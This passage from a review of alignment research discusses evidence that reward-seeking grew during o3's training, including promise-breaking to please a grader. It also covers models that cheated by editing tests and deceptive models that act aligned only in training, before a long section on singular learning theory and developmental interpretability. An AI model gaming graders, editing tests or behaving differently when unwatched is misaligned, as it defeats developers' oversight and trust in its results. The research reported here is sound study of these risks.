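| Saved version | Broke the promise when the grader wanted completion | Broke it when the grader wanted honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

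A simple habit of finishing tasks can't explain the bottom row, because the two late copies went through the same reinforcement learning. A general respect for authority can't explain it either, because the leadership wanted honesty in the case where the model broke its promise 87% of the time. A second scenario, in which the model faced pressure to falsify official reports, produced a similar contrast between early and late versions.

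The team also used trivial preferences, such as single or double quotation marks in code. It set the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and EU law against one another in pairs. If R₁ is how often the model uses a style when the first authority prefers it and the second opposes it, and R₂ is how often it does so when they swap sides, the measure is

Δ = ln(R₁/(1 − R₁)) − ln(R₂/(1 − R₂)).

On this scale, a rise from 90% to 99% counts as much as one from 50% to about 92%, so the measure stays useful when a model already uses a style nearly all the time. Averaged over 14 kinds of programming task, the gap in favour of the grader grew during training. The gaps between the other authorities changed comparatively little, which suggests that the later versions hadn't simply become better at learning from documents.

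To check the measure, the researchers applied it to models they had trained to please a particular authority. The measure usually identified the right authority, but the model trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four sets of tasks. They also tested two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained on programming problems until they cheated by editing the tests. The average shift towards the grader's preferred style rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5.

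All the evidence about growth during training comes from one run of one model family, mostly on short tasks. The invented documents may also have changed the models in ways the team didn't measure. In the early version of o3, for example, both sets of documents made promise-breaking much rarer.

Højmark and colleagues also cite two reports that Anthropic published in 2026, which support the same conclusion. In the first, a monitor reading the activations of Claude Opus 4.8 found signs of awareness of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even though neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned grading. In the second, steering Claude Fable 5 away from its internal representation of the grader changed the model's behaviour and reduced the reward it earned in training. This steering method, which developed from the cheese vector, has thus produced some of the evidence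 against Turner's original expectation about reward.

### Christiano's judgement and shard theory's replies

In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano says that recent evidence has only made it look more likely that training will produce reward-seeking models. He isn't certain that more training of the current kind would make models seek reward robustly. The alternatives could be worse, because a system with ambitious long-term goals might behave well in every evaluation just to get deployed.

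Shard theory's authors could reply that their account of learning allows for this. A language model that reasons about what the grader will check, and then earns reward, is much like the pizza eater in Turner's example who keeps thinking about reward. Training makes both the reasoning and the action more likely next time. The late version of o3 reasoned this way before breaking some of its promises.

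This reply preserves the mechanism but not Turner's accompanying forecast that reward would be a secondary motive in AI systems. It also makes the theory harder to test. If the theory is compatible with both agents that seek reward and agents that don't, its proponents need to predict which kind a given course of training will produce.

Proponents of shard theory could also point out that reward-seeking seems to depend on context, as a shard would. Højmark and colleagues treat it as a property of a model in a particular kind of situation, and suggest that the same model might try to please users in ordinary chat and graders in programming tasks. In their results, reward-seeking clearly grew on short Python problems and the promise-breaking task, but the results were mixed on moral dilemmas and more realistic programming. Under shard theory, this difference would depend on the situations in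 which thinking about the grader had earned reward. The researchers suggest that the models may instead have sometimes failed to recall the invented documents. To decide between these explanations, someone could train copies of a model with visible graders in different kinds of task, and predict beforehand where each copy would follow the grader.

Another reply is that a model can follow a grader without valuing reward. It might please its grader to avoid modification and so protect some other goal, and the definition that Højmark and colleagues use deliberately covers both motives. The distinction matters when nobody is watching, because a model with another goal would then have no reason to keep pleasing the grader. But it does little to defend Turner's practical expectation, since in either case the model's beliefs about its grader can override what its developers want.

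Finally, models may have picked up the idea of reward-seeking from text. In January 2025, Anthropic reported that training a model on documents that discuss reward hacking, but don't demonstrate it, can induce reward hacking. Such text may explain why a language model can pursue a grader that a maze-solving network could never represent. But o3 had learned from its pretraining text before the reinforcement learning run began, so that text alone can't explain why the grader's influence grew during the run.

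That growth is closer to what LawrenceC expected from training on a wider range of tasks. Pleasing the grader works in almost every task, while any narrower habit eventually fails at some task.

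## Singular learning theory and the measurement of a network's complexity

Developmental interpretability started with equations for calculating what a network will learn, which shard theory never had. Watanabe had proved these equations for an idealised learner, so the program's first experiments had to show how far they apply to real networks.

### Why ordinary statistics fails for neural networks

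The output of a tiny network that multiplies its input by w₁ and then by w₂ depends only on the product of the two weights. If the right answer is always six times the input, the weights (2, 3), (1, 6) and (−1, −6) all give the right answer. Larger networks have many more ways to change their weights without changing their outputs. For example, many networks use ReLU units, which pass on positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero. Doubling the weights into such a unit and halving the weights out of it leaves every output of the network unchanged.

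The standard theorems of statistics assume that different weights always give different predictions, and that even a tiny change in the weights has some effect. Statisticians call a model regular if it meets these conditions and singular if it doesn't. In a regular model with plenty of data, the plausible weights form a bell-shaped cloud around a single best setting. In the two-weight network, they lie along the curve w₁w₂ = 6. If the right answer is always zero, they lie along two lines that cross at the origin. At the crossing, either weight can change alone without affecting the predictions, but not both together, so the number of free directions is no longer well defined.

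In Filan's *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet* (2024), an AXRP interview, Murfet called the ReLU kind of freedom boring because it exists throughout the network's weight space. It is more interesting that different solutions to the same task can have different amounts of freedom, and SLT describes how these differences affect learning.

### The free energy formula

The theory's idealised learner is Bayesian. It starts with a prior, φ(w), which gives a probability to every setting w of the weights. As data arrives, it raises the probability of settings that predict the data well and lowers the probability of the others. After n data points, the probability of w is proportional to exp(−nLₙ(w))φ(w), where Lₙ(w) is the average loss of w on those points. The loss on each point is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the right answer.

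To compare two groups of similar solutions, the learner adds up this quantity over all the weights in each group. The free energy of a group is the negative logarithm of its total:

F = −log ∫ exp(−nLₙ(w)) φ(w) dw.

A group with lower free energy is more probable. Watanabe proved that when n is large,

F ≈ nL + λ log n,

where L is the loss of the best weights in the group, log is the natural logarithm, and λ is a number called the learning coefficient. The approximation leaves out terms that grow more slowly than log n. In a regular model with d weights, λ is d/2, and the formula becomes the Bayesian information criterion, a standard tool for choosing between statistical models. In a singular model λ can be far smaller than d/2.

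The learning coefficient, λ, measures how quickly the set of good solutions shrinks as the allowed loss falls toward its minimum. For small ε, the volume of weights whose loss is within ε of the minimum is proportional to ε^λ, apart from a possible logarithmic factor. *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* (Furman and Lau, 2024) compares two losses. For w₁² + w₂², λ is 1, so halving ε halves the area of good weights. For w₁²w₂⁴, λ is 1/4, so halving ε leaves about 84% of the area. A solution with a low λ is simple in the sense that specifying its weights takes little information.

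When the loss near a solution is a sum of squares, λ is half the number of squares. The two-weight network whose answer is six has one square, because the loss rises only when the weights move off the curve, so λ is 1/2. But counting free directions isn't always enough to compare solutions. *Quantifying Degeneracy in Singular Models via the Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Murfet and Wei, 2023) gives the example of the loss (w₁ − 1)²(w₁² + w₂²)⁴, which is zero along the line w₁ = 1 and at the origin. The line has a free direction and the origin has none, so counting them would suggest that λ is lower on the line. However, the loss near the origin rises only with the eighth power of the distance, so λ is 1/4 there and 1/2 on the line. With enough data, the Bayesian learner ends up near the origin.

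Now suppose a network can solve a task in two ways. Solution A has a loss of 0.10 and a λ of 20, while solution B is more accurate but more complex, with a loss of 0.09 and a λ of 60. Their free energies are equal when

0.10n + 20 log n = 0.09n + 60 log n,

which simplifies to n = 4,000 log n. The solution is about 43,000 data points.

| Data points | Free energy of A | Free energy of B | Favoured solution |
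|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1,184 | 1,453 | A |
| 42,640 | 4,477 | 4,477 | Neither |
| 100,000 | 10,230 | 9,691 | B |

B eventually becomes more probable than A because the penalty for its complexity grows only with the logarithm of n, while the benefit of its accuracy grows with n itself. The switch is abrupt. By this formula, A is about 20 billion times as probable as B at 40,000 data points, and B is about 2 billion times as probable as A at 45,000. In SLT, such a switch is called a phase transition. Researchers in developmental interpretability hoped to find its counterpart in ordinary training.

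### Estimating the learning coefficient

Calculating λ exactly requires difficult algebraic geometry, and mathematicians have done it for only a few types of model. In 2013 Watanabe showed how to estimate λ from random samples of the weights. Lau, Murfet and Wei adapted this method to a single trained network by sampling only near its weights, which gives an estimate of the local learning coefficient (LLC).

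1. Start at the trained weights, w*, and calculate their loss on the whole dataset, Lₙ(w*).
2. Pick a small random batch of data and change the current weights w by (ε/2)[γ(w* − w) − (n/log n)∇L(w)] + noise. Here ∇L(w) is the slope of the loss on the batch, ε is the step size, and γ sets the strength of a pull back towards w*. The noise is a random number for each weight, with variance ε.
3. Repeat this thousands of times and record the loss at each step. Discard the early part of the run, before the loss levels off, and average the rest to get L̄.
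4. Calculate the estimate, λ̂ = n(L̄ − Lₙ(w*))/log n.

The noise pushes the weights away from w*, and the slope pushes them back wherever the loss rises. If many directions are free or nearly free, the weights can move far from w* while L̄ stays close to the starting loss. With 100,000 data points and an average rise in loss of 0.002, for example, the estimate is 200/11.5, or about 17.

Theory fixes the factor 1/log n, but researchers must choose the other settings. Lau and colleagues found that the step size matters most. If it is too small, the weights don't have time to spread out and the estimate is too low. If it is too large, numerical errors inflate the estimate or make the run diverge. They recommend a check borrowed from a more exact sampling method, which rejects steps with large errors. The step size is about right if that method would accept 90–95% of the steps.

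The strength of the pull back to the start also has to be set carefully. Too strong a pull obscures the information in the loss, while too weak a pull may let the weights drift to a place with lower loss than w*, which can make the estimate negative. A negative estimate is recognizably wrong because complexity can't be below zero. An estimate that is moderately too low because the run was too short is harder to notice.

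### Checks against known answers

The 2023 paper had modest evidence that the method worked. Lau, Murfet and Wei recovered the known values in models with two weights, but their main aim was to rank solutions correctly. They also trained a network with 1.9 million weights to recognise handwritten digits. As they expected, the estimates were lower for solutions found by an optimiser designed to seek more freedom than for those found by ordinary training.

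In February 2024, Furman and Lau ran a much larger check of the method on deep linear networks. These networks multiply their input by a series of matrices and have no ReLU units, so the two-weight network above is the smallest example. They can compute only what a single matrix could, but their weights have a complicated geometry. The mathematician Miki Aoyagi had recently derived a formula for the learning coefficients of these networks.

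Furman and Lau generated hundreds of random networks, with about a thousand to 100 million weights, and compared each estimate of λ with the exact value from Aoyagi's formula. The estimates followed the exact values closely at all sizes, including when ordinary training had found the weights. They used 10,000 steps of size 5 × 10⁻⁷ for the smallest networks and 50,000 steps of size 2 × 10⁻⁸ for the largest. They tuned these settings once for each size class, and some runs diverged. Aoyagi's formula gives the lowest λ among all the perfect solutions, while the estimate is for one solution chosen at random. Furman and Lau expected the two to be close but weren't certain.

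This check tests the estimation method, and the method could easily have failed. Timaeus counted the result as progress on one of the main uncertainties it had named at its launch. But networks in practical use are nonlinear, and nobody knows the exact values for deep nonlinear networks. In a small ReLU network, Furman and Lau could only show that their method agreed with a slower, more exact sampler. They also confirmed that the estimate stayed the same when they rescaled ReLU weights in ways that leave the outputs unchanged.

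*Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models*, published in August 2026, gives an algorithm for computing the exact learning coefficient of any polynomial model with two parameters. It also notes that the sampling method is not guaranteed to converge, and that its settings can take a lot of work to calibrate without known values to check against.

Researchers therefore mostly compare estimates between similar networks rather than rely on a single figure. Lau, Furman and colleagues added an experiment on ResNet18, a standard image classifier, in *The Local Learning Coefficient* (2025), the published version of the 2023 paper. Larger training steps, smaller batches and more momentum (which carries part of each step into the next) all lowered the LLC estimates and improved accuracy on new images. The loss on the training images usually reached zero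 whatever the settings, so it couldn't have been used to tell the networks apart. This fits the idea that a lower LLC goes with better generalisation, but the true LLCs of these networks are unknown.

### The toy model of superposition

In *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (October 2023), Chen, Lau and colleagues tested the free energy formula itself on a small network that compresses six numbers into two and then tries to reconstruct all six. In each example, only one of the six numbers is above zero. To succeed, the network must store more features than there are dimensions to hold them, which is called superposition.

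The network represents each of the six inputs as an arrow in a plane. Each arrow has two coordinates and each input has an adjustable offset, for 18 weights in all. Chen and colleagues proved that the slope of the loss is zero when the tips of the arrows form certain regular polygons. The hexagon includes an arrow for all six inputs, while the pentagon leaves out one input and represents the other five better.

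These shapes are simple enough that λ can be found by counting the constrained directions and halving the total. Rotating the whole hexagon changes no outputs, which leaves 17 of the 18 directions constrained and makes λ 8.5. The pentagon can also rotate, and the ignored input's arrow and offset can vary, which frees three more directions and lowers λ to 7.

| | Pentagon | Hexagon |
|---|---|---|
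| Loss | 0.06874 | 0.04819 |
| λ | 7 | 8.5 |
| Constant from the prior | 3.62 | 6.38 |

With little data, a Bayesian learner should favour the pentagon because it is simpler, and with more data it should switch to the hexagon. Chen and colleagues calculated that the switch would come at 601 data points. They drew samples from the Bayesian learner's distribution over weights, using ten random datasets of each size, and counted the corners of each polygon. Hexagons became more common than pentagons between 600 and 700 data points.

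The agreement is good, but it depends on the constant in the last row of the table. Without it, the formula nL + λ log n would put the switch at about 445. The prior in this experiment favoured small weights, and the hexagon has longer arrows, so it needs more data to overcome the prior. Chen and colleagues assumed that this effect accounts for most of the constant term, which the theory doesn't otherwise specify. They could not classify the samples reliably below about 400 data points.

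Next they trained the same network the usual way, with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which is gradient descent on small random batches. They used 1,000 examples and started close to a four-sided shape to make transitions easier to see. Fewer than ten of the 30 runs had a transition. In those runs, the loss stayed level and then dropped suddenly, and the estimated LLC jumped at each drop. Between drops, the weights were close to one of the polygons or its variants. Another 400 runs, which started from samples of the Bayesian distribution, showed the same general pattern of falling loss and rising complexity.

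But none of the runs went from the pentagon to the hexagon, even though the same calculation makes the hexagon more than a thousand times as probable as the pentagon with 1,000 examples. Chen and colleagues suggested that this change might be possible but very unlikely at any one step.

They proposed the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis, that whenever training moves from one solution to another, a Bayesian learner would make the same move at some amount of data. They did not claim the converse, that training would follow every Bayesian transition. A drop in both loss and complexity would have counted against the hypothesis, and they saw none. All but two of the transitions were consistent with it. The evidence for those two was inconclusive because a Bayesian learner would make them at such small amounts of data that minor errors in λ or the constant could mean they don't occur.

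### Does gradient descent behave like a Bayesian learner?

The missing hexagon illustrates the main objection to applying SLT to real networks. A Bayesian learner compares all possible weights at once, but gradient descent uses only its current weights and the slope around them, so where it ends up depends on where it started and the path it took. Bayesian transitions also happen as the amount of data grows, while those in training happen as the number of steps grows, often on a fixed dataset. In the AXRP interview, Murfet said that inferring one kind of transition from the other was "not a theoretically justified step at this point" in a rigorous sense.

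A related argument is that gradient descent can find a complicated solution only if it can learn it in small pieces, each of which reduces the loss by itself. Someone who changes one digit at a time can soon open a six-digit combination lock that clicks whenever a digit is right, but has little hope with one that gives no sign until all six are right. A Bayesian learner considers all million combinations together, so the clicks make no difference to it. The free energy formula likewise has no term for how easy a solution is to reach, so two solutions can have the same loss and the same λ even though training easily finds one and never finds the other.

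This argument also offers another explanation for the drops in loss and jumps in complexity. As Chen and colleagues note, earlier research had shown that deep linear networks learn the strongest patterns in their data first and add weaker ones later. Other work had proved that gradient descent moves from simple to more complex solutions in some nonlinear models. Chen and colleagues read these results as support for their own account. But the same sequence could arise because some pieces are learnable before others, without any Bayesian trade-off between accuracy and complexity. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers need cases where the explanations predict different outcomes. In one such case, the switch from pentagon to hexagon, training didn't do what a Bayesian learner would.

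A reviewer on an alignment forum viewed the agenda favourably overall and praised its balance of theory and experiment, but said it lacked two things. One was a link between SGD and Bayesian learning, which takes too much computation to carry out exactly. The reviewer suggested extending the theory to a practical algorithm that approaches Bayesian learning in the limit. Perhaps some geometric quantity determines how long such an algorithm takes, much as λ determines how much data a Bayesian learner needs. That quantity would supply the missing term for how easy a solution is to reach.

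The other thing missing was an explanation of what makes neural networks special among singular models. The reviewer also doubted that research should centre on phase transitions. Explaining why networks generalise seemed more important for alignment, because developers need to know when good behaviour will carry over to new situations.

Skalse (2023) argued in *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* that SLT alone can't explain why neural networks tend to find simple functions that generalise, because a low λ need not mean a simple function. Someone can design a model in which complicated functions have the most freedom, and a Bayesian learner would then favour those. Skalse didn't think the gap between Bayesian learning and gradient descent was a serious problem, since experiments suggest that the two give similar results.

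Lau and colleagues accepted this and constructed an extreme case, a model with a single weight w between 0 and 1. Its output is w⁸ times a simple function plus (1 − w⁸) times a random lookup table. The simple function has a λ of 1/2 and the table has a λ of 1/16, so the model favours the table. They replied that λ measures how complex a solution is for a particular model to implement. They conjectured that it may match a more general kind of simplicity in neural networks, whose weights act more like a program's source code than like a dial between two functions.

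Another objection is that, even for a perfect Bayesian learner, Watanabe's formula is exact only as the amount of data goes to infinity. The forum post *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* argues that in a network with very many weights, the errors at realistic amounts of data could be enormous. Even in the toy model, which had 18 weights, the constant term moved the predicted switch from 445 to 601.

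### The program's replies

The program's researchers most often reply that the link to real training is a conjecture to test. In Filan's *Jesse Hoogland on Singular Learning Theory*, a later AXRP interview, Hoogland said that much of the work is checking how far Bayesian predictions carry over to SGD. Murfet similarly treated it as an open question whether phase transitions are relevant to very large models. In the next experiments, researchers looked for stages in the training of small language models.

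There are also mathematical reasons to expect some similarity. Each step of SGD uses a random batch, so its direction is noisy. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) presents the argument that, with small steps and small batches, this noise makes SGD behave like a sampler. If training runs long enough, SGD visits weights about as often as a version of the Bayesian distribution would predict. The argument assumes that the pattern of the noise changes slowly as the weights change. The argument also describes where training eventually settles, while the objection is about paths that may never reach that point.

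*Math for AI safety* (2026), an introduction for mathematicians, acknowledges that singular learning theory is exact only for Bayesian learning but argues that network training is closer to Bayesian learning than it seems. It cites a derivation of SGD and many other training methods as approximations to a single Bayesian rule. The derivation relates individual training updates to that rule, but it doesn't show that training will reach the solutions that a Bayesian learner prefers.

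*Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials* (August 2026) deals more directly with movement through the space of weights. It proves that under one local search method, gradient descent with added random noise, the weights drift along the set of perfect solutions towards places with more freedom, and that the pull becomes stronger as they approach. The paper acknowledges that there is little reason in advance to expect local search methods to prefer singular solutions. The proof doesn't cover networks with ReLU units, whose loss isn't smooth enough. It also covers only movement among solutions that are already perfect, so it doesn't show whether training will find a way from a pentagon to a better hexagon.

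Another reply is to claim only that the LLC describes the shape of the loss around a given set of weights, which exists however the network arrived there. *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026) takes this approach, treating the neighbourhood of each point on the training path as a small Bayesian model of its own. Researchers can then measure how the geometry changes during training without assuming that a Bayesian learner would have taken the same path. This makes the LLC easier to defend as a measurement, but gives up predicting which solution training will reach. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (January 2026) still described the theory as verified for Bayesian learning in small models and only "conjecturally related" to the stages seen in ordinary training.

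## Developmental interpretability on language models

Nobody can check a language model's LLC against an exact value, so an estimate is useful only if it reveals something that other methods can confirm. Timaeus and its collaborators at the University of Melbourne began with a very small model and later tested several new tools on it.

### Five stages of training

In *The Developmental Landscape of In-Context Learning* (2024), Hoogland, Wang and colleagues trained a language model with about 3 million weights. Like nearly all language models, it is a transformer, a network in which components called attention heads copy information from earlier tokens to later ones. It has two layers of eight heads each and lacks the other processing units of full-size transformers.

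The team estimated the LLC at many points during training, smoothed the resulting curve and placed a boundary wherever it briefly levelled off. In SLT, a Bayesian learner stays near one solution until it switches to another with a different LLC, so a plateau in the curve might separate one solution from the next. The boundaries divided training into five stages, and the team looked for changes in the model's behaviour and internal structure during each.

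| Training steps | What changed |
|---|---|
| 0–900 | The model learned which token tends to follow the current one |
| 900–6,500 | It began to use the positions of tokens and learned common sequences of three or four |
| 6,500–8,500 | The first half of the induction circuit formed |
| 8,500–17,000 | The second half formed |
| 17,000–50,000 | The team found no significant change |

The induction circuit lets a model continue a sequence that has already appeared in the same text. If a story mentions "Mary Poole" and later "Mary", the circuit makes "Poole" more likely to come next. Heads in the first layer add information about the preceding token to each token's activations, so the activations at "Poole" record that it followed "Mary". At the second "Mary", heads in the second layer use this record to find "Poole" and copy it. This is a simple form of in-context learning, in which a model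 uses earlier parts of a text to predict later parts.

A second network, with about 50,000 weights, learned to infer a hidden linear rule from examples and apply it to a new number. Its LLC curve also showed five stages. In the first, the network ignored the examples and answered close to zero, which is the best guess without them. In the second, it learned to use them. In the third and fourth, it got worse on unusually large inputs while still improving on typical ones. The team also compared this network's LLC with statistics based on the Hessian (the matrix of second derivatives of the loss), which showed no clear boundaries between stages.

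Most of the stages therefore match something the network learned, which was not guaranteed. The companion post, *Stagewise Development in Neural Networks*, stressed that this way of finding stages doesn't depend on the type of model or data. That would suit the founders' hope of noticing dangerous capabilities as they form. But the LLC shows only that something has changed. To find out what, the team needed separate measures for each network. For the language model, they knew what to look for because earlier researchers had found induction circuits in transformers of this design. They also expected only large changes to show up in the curve.

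Some of the stages don't fit the theory well. In SLT's standard account, loss falls while complexity rises, but the language model's LLC fell in the third stage. The regression network's LLC fell in its third and fourth stages, while its predictions for typical inputs improved. This is hard to reconcile with the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis, because a Bayesian learner should have preferred a simpler and more accurate solution from the start. Part of the drop in the regression network's LLC may come from weights that shrank to zero and left its outputs insensitive to many other weights. Hoogland and colleagues say that fully explaining these stages is an open problem.

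They later renamed the paper *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, where degeneracy means the freedom to change weights without changing the loss. The new title makes a causal claim, but in the text they call the evidence preliminary and leave establishing a causal connection to future work.

### Telling attention heads apart

A single LLC for a whole network can't show which part of it is changing. In *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024) refined the measure in two ways. They let only one attention head's weights vary while the rest stayed fixed, which gives the complexity of that head. They also computed the measure on another kind of text, such as computer code, instead of the training text, to see how much of the complexity matters for that kind of text.

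They applied both refinements to the same 3-million-weight model. Heads with the same function had similar LLC curves over training. A standard clustering algorithm, given only the curves, sorted the heads into the same groups as an analysis of their behaviour did. Heads that follow a simple procedure, such as induction, ended with low LLCs, while heads that memorise many multigrams (common combinations of tokens, sometimes with gaps between them) had the highest.

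The two induction heads ended training with nearly identical LLCs on ordinary text, but one had a much higher LLC on code. Wang and colleagues predicted that this head had specialised in patterns common in code, and checked by ablation, which means switching a component off and seeing which predictions get worse. Without this head, the model did worst on passages full of punctuation and special characters, as predicted. The test is small, but it provides independent evidence because ablation doesn't depend on SLT.

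Wang and colleagues also looked at whether the two layers work together. A one-layer transformer can learn only simple multigrams, so they used text generated by one to measure how much each head had learned about them. From the third stage of training, this measure fell for the multigram heads in the first layer and rose for heads in the second. They took this as evidence of a previously unknown circuit in which the layers work together on more complex multigrams, and supported it with other interpretability techniques. They relied on the estimates only to rank the heads correctly, and used whole curves over training because the final values would have shown much less.

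### How a component responds to a change in the data

In 2025 the program added a measure, susceptibility, that gives detailed results without a training history. *Structural Inference* (Baker, Wang and colleagues, 2025) borrowed it from physics, where it describes, for example, how strongly a material's magnetisation responds to a magnetic field. For a neural network, it describes how a component would respond if one kind of data became slightly more common.

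Researchers don't have to retrain the network to estimate this. They sample weights close to the trained ones, as they do for the LLC, and calculate

χ = −Cov(φ, ℓ − L).

Here φ is the rise in the overall loss when only one head's weights vary, ℓ is the loss on one particular token, L is the average loss, and Cov is the covariance, which is positive when two quantities tend to rise together. If most small changes to a head that raise the overall loss also make the model worse at predicting "Poole" after "Mary", the susceptibility is negative, which suggests that the head helps with that prediction. If those changes make "Poole" more likely, the susceptibility is positive and the head probably hinders it.

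Baker and colleagues calculated susceptibilities for all sixteen heads of the 3-million-weight model, using 20,000 tokens from each of several datasets. They then looked for the main patterns of variation. The strongest pattern accounted for 95% of the variation in the first layer and 99% in the second, and mostly separated the starts of words from their ends. The second strongest accounted for only 1.8% and 0.4%, but it separated the five heads in the induction circuit from the other eleven. The same separation appeared in all four independently trained copies of the model.

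Earlier work had identified the heads of this circuit, mainly by which tokens they draw information from, so the result shows that susceptibilities can recover known structure. Susceptibilities also measure something different from ablation, since the two had almost no correlation for individual tokens. Without the earlier work, a researcher might not have known that a pattern accounting for 0.4% of the variation deserved attention.

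*Towards Spectroscopy* (2026) applied susceptibilities to Pythia-14M, a public language model with 14 million weights, and found 510 interpretable groups of tokens. Of these, 50.8% matched features found by sparse autoencoders. The rest might be structure that sparse autoencoders miss, but the match rate alone isn't enough to tell. The groups stayed coherent when the researchers measured them with models of up to 1.4 billion weights.

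### Which training examples matter

Influence functions, an older statistical tool, estimate how a model would change if one training example counted for more. The classical formula requires the Hessian's inverse, which doesn't exist when some weights can change without affecting the loss. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (Kreer, Wu and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by sampling nearby weights and measuring whether the losses on two examples rise and fall together. If they do, training on one example should help with the other.

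The best check is to retrain a network on different subsets of the data and compare the results with the predictions. Kreer and colleagues did this with an image classifier of about 2 million weights. Their method predicted the results about as well as EK-FAC, a leading approximation to the classical formula, but took about five times as long. When they fine-tuned the language model Pythia-14M, EK-FAC made better predictions. They attributed this to the difficulty of sampling language models' weights.

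On the largest Pythia models, Bayesian influence functions were about 100 times faster than EK-FAC at tracing 18 test texts to 400 training sequences. Retraining models of that size would have taken too much compute, so the researchers compared speed and could not check accuracy by retraining. In a model with 2.8 billion weights, the method linked "She" with the French "elle" and "3" with "three". These links are sensible, but they don't show that the method can predict the effect of removing an example from the training data. Bayesian influence functions are the program's clearest example of a method that could be useful to people with no interest in SLT, but the case for using them on large models still depends mostly on speed.

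### Choosing data to produce a structure

Susceptibilities predict how a network's structure responds to a change in the data. Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, ran the calculation backwards to find what change in the data would produce a wanted structure. If χ is a table of susceptibilities, dh a small change in the data and dμ the resulting change in structure, then

dμ = χ dh, and so dh = χ†dμ,

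where χ† (the pseudoinverse) picks out the smallest change in the data that gives the desired result.

For example, suppose one extra unit of repeated phrases raises structure A by 3 and structure B by 1, while one extra unit of bracketed text raises A by 1 and B by 2. A developer wants to raise A by 5 and leave B unchanged. Adding two units of repeated phrases and removing one of bracketed text does this, because 3 × 2 − 1 = 5 and 1 × 2 − 2 = 0.

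Wang and Murfet first used the idea to control the induction circuit in the 3-million-parameter model. They used susceptibilities to find the tokens most closely tied to the circuit, then trained four models at each of four settings, giving those tokens zero, one, two or four times their normal weight. The induction heads almost completely failed to form at zero weight, and formed sooner at double or quadruple weight. Normal training usually produced one induction head, while quadruple weight often produced three.

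Someone who understood induction could have guessed that a model needs repeated sequences to learn it. The second experiment, whose result was harder to predict, trained small transformers to judge whether a sequence of brackets is correctly nested, as "(())" is and "))((" isn't. The training data left out every sequence with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets in the wrong order, so a network could get every training example right either by checking the nesting or by just counting. Testing a network on the omitted sequences shows which rule it learned, since only a network that checks nesting will reject them.

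Both rules have zero loss, so the free energy formula favours the one with the lower LLC. Wang and Murfet measured susceptibilities in 30 trained networks to find training examples that would raise one rule's LLC more than the other's. They then generated more examples of two kinds. "Almost nested" sequences are correct except for two extra closing brackets at the end, and should make the nesting rule more complex. "Almost equal" sequences have two extra brackets of one type, and were meant to make the counting rule more complex. Both rules reject both kinds, so the new examples don't directly indicate which rule to learn. Wang and Murfet then trained 100 new networks on each dataset.

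| Training data | Measured effect on the LLCs | Average accuracy on the missing sequences |
|---|---|---|
| Original | – | 0.310 |
| More "almost nested" | Rose for nesting, hardly changed for counting | 0.004 |
| More "almost equal" | Fell for both rules, and much further for nesting | 0.497 |

The first change worked as planned, and all 100 networks learned to count. The second was meant to make counting more complex. It also moved the networks in the intended direction, but it did so by making nesting simpler. Wang and Murfet suggest that the equations, which hold for very small changes in the data, may not apply to changes this large.

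This is the program's strongest test so far of whether Bayesian reasoning can guide ordinary training, because the theory predicted how networks would behave before anyone had trained them. It predicted the direction of the change better than the proportions. With 100,000 examples, a difference of 2 between the LLCs would make a Bayesian learner favour the simpler rule by 10 billion to one. Unless the LLCs are almost equal, such a learner would nearly always choose the same rule, but training on the original data produced a mixture.

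### The same theory for agents

*Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* extends the free energy formula to agents that learn from reward. It replaces the loss with regret, the difference between the best possible average reward and the reward the agent gets. It proves that an idealised Bayesian learner trades regret against the LLC in much the same way, and predicts that agents will move from simple, poor strategies to complex, better ones.

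The experiment used a small grid world with a piece of cheese, similar to the mazes in the shard theory work. The cheese was in the top-left corner in about a third of the runs and anywhere on the grid in the rest. At first, the agent moved up and left at random. Then it headed reliably for the top-left region, passing through the cheese on the way when it could. Finally, it went straight to the cheese wherever it was. At each of these changes, regret dropped sharply and the estimated LLC jumped.

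In this setting, the agent learns to head for the corner before it learns the intended behaviour, so an agent whose training stopped early would keep the wrong goal. On SLT's explanation, heading for the corner comes first because it is a simpler strategy. As in the toy model, though, the same stages could arise without any Bayesian trade-off.

### From detection to design

In its review of 2024, Timaeus said it had confirmed basic predictions of SLT. It had feared that large models would need an impractical number of samples, but a few hundred often gave consistent estimates, though these can still be wrong.

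Timaeus now divided its work into "reading" a network's structure and "writing" it by choosing the training data. It also started two nearer-term projects with the UK's AI Security Institute. One was about whether SLT could be used to tell if a model passes a safety evaluation because it has memorised the answers. The other was about how far a model's weights can be compressed, which affects how easily someone could steal them. Timaeus hoped to show concrete safety improvements in current frontier models within six to twelve months.

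Later in 2025, Hoogland clarified what the program's name, "developmental interpretability", meant. Many people were using it for any study of how networks change during training, which doesn't require SLT. Hoogland reserved it for a procedure in which researchers treat ordinary training as if it were Bayesian learning, use SLT to derive predictions and measurements, and then try them on real networks. The aims of the wider agenda had also grown beyond understanding how networks learn. Researchers had studied development partly because the LLC is a single number, which gives little information unless it is measured repeatedly over training. Susceptibilities, by contrast, can reveal a lot about a network at a single moment. Hoogland still considered development central to how the work would help with safety, but expected the tools to be useful for controlling networks as well as understanding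 them.

The talk *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety* (Hoogland, 2025) went further and described alignment as a matter of choosing the right data. Training the same network design on different data gives completely different models, whereas different designs often learn similar representations from the same data. Existing alignment techniques also mostly apply ordinary training methods to different data. Hoogland worried most about a deceptive model that behaves exactly like an aligned one throughout training and differently afterwards.

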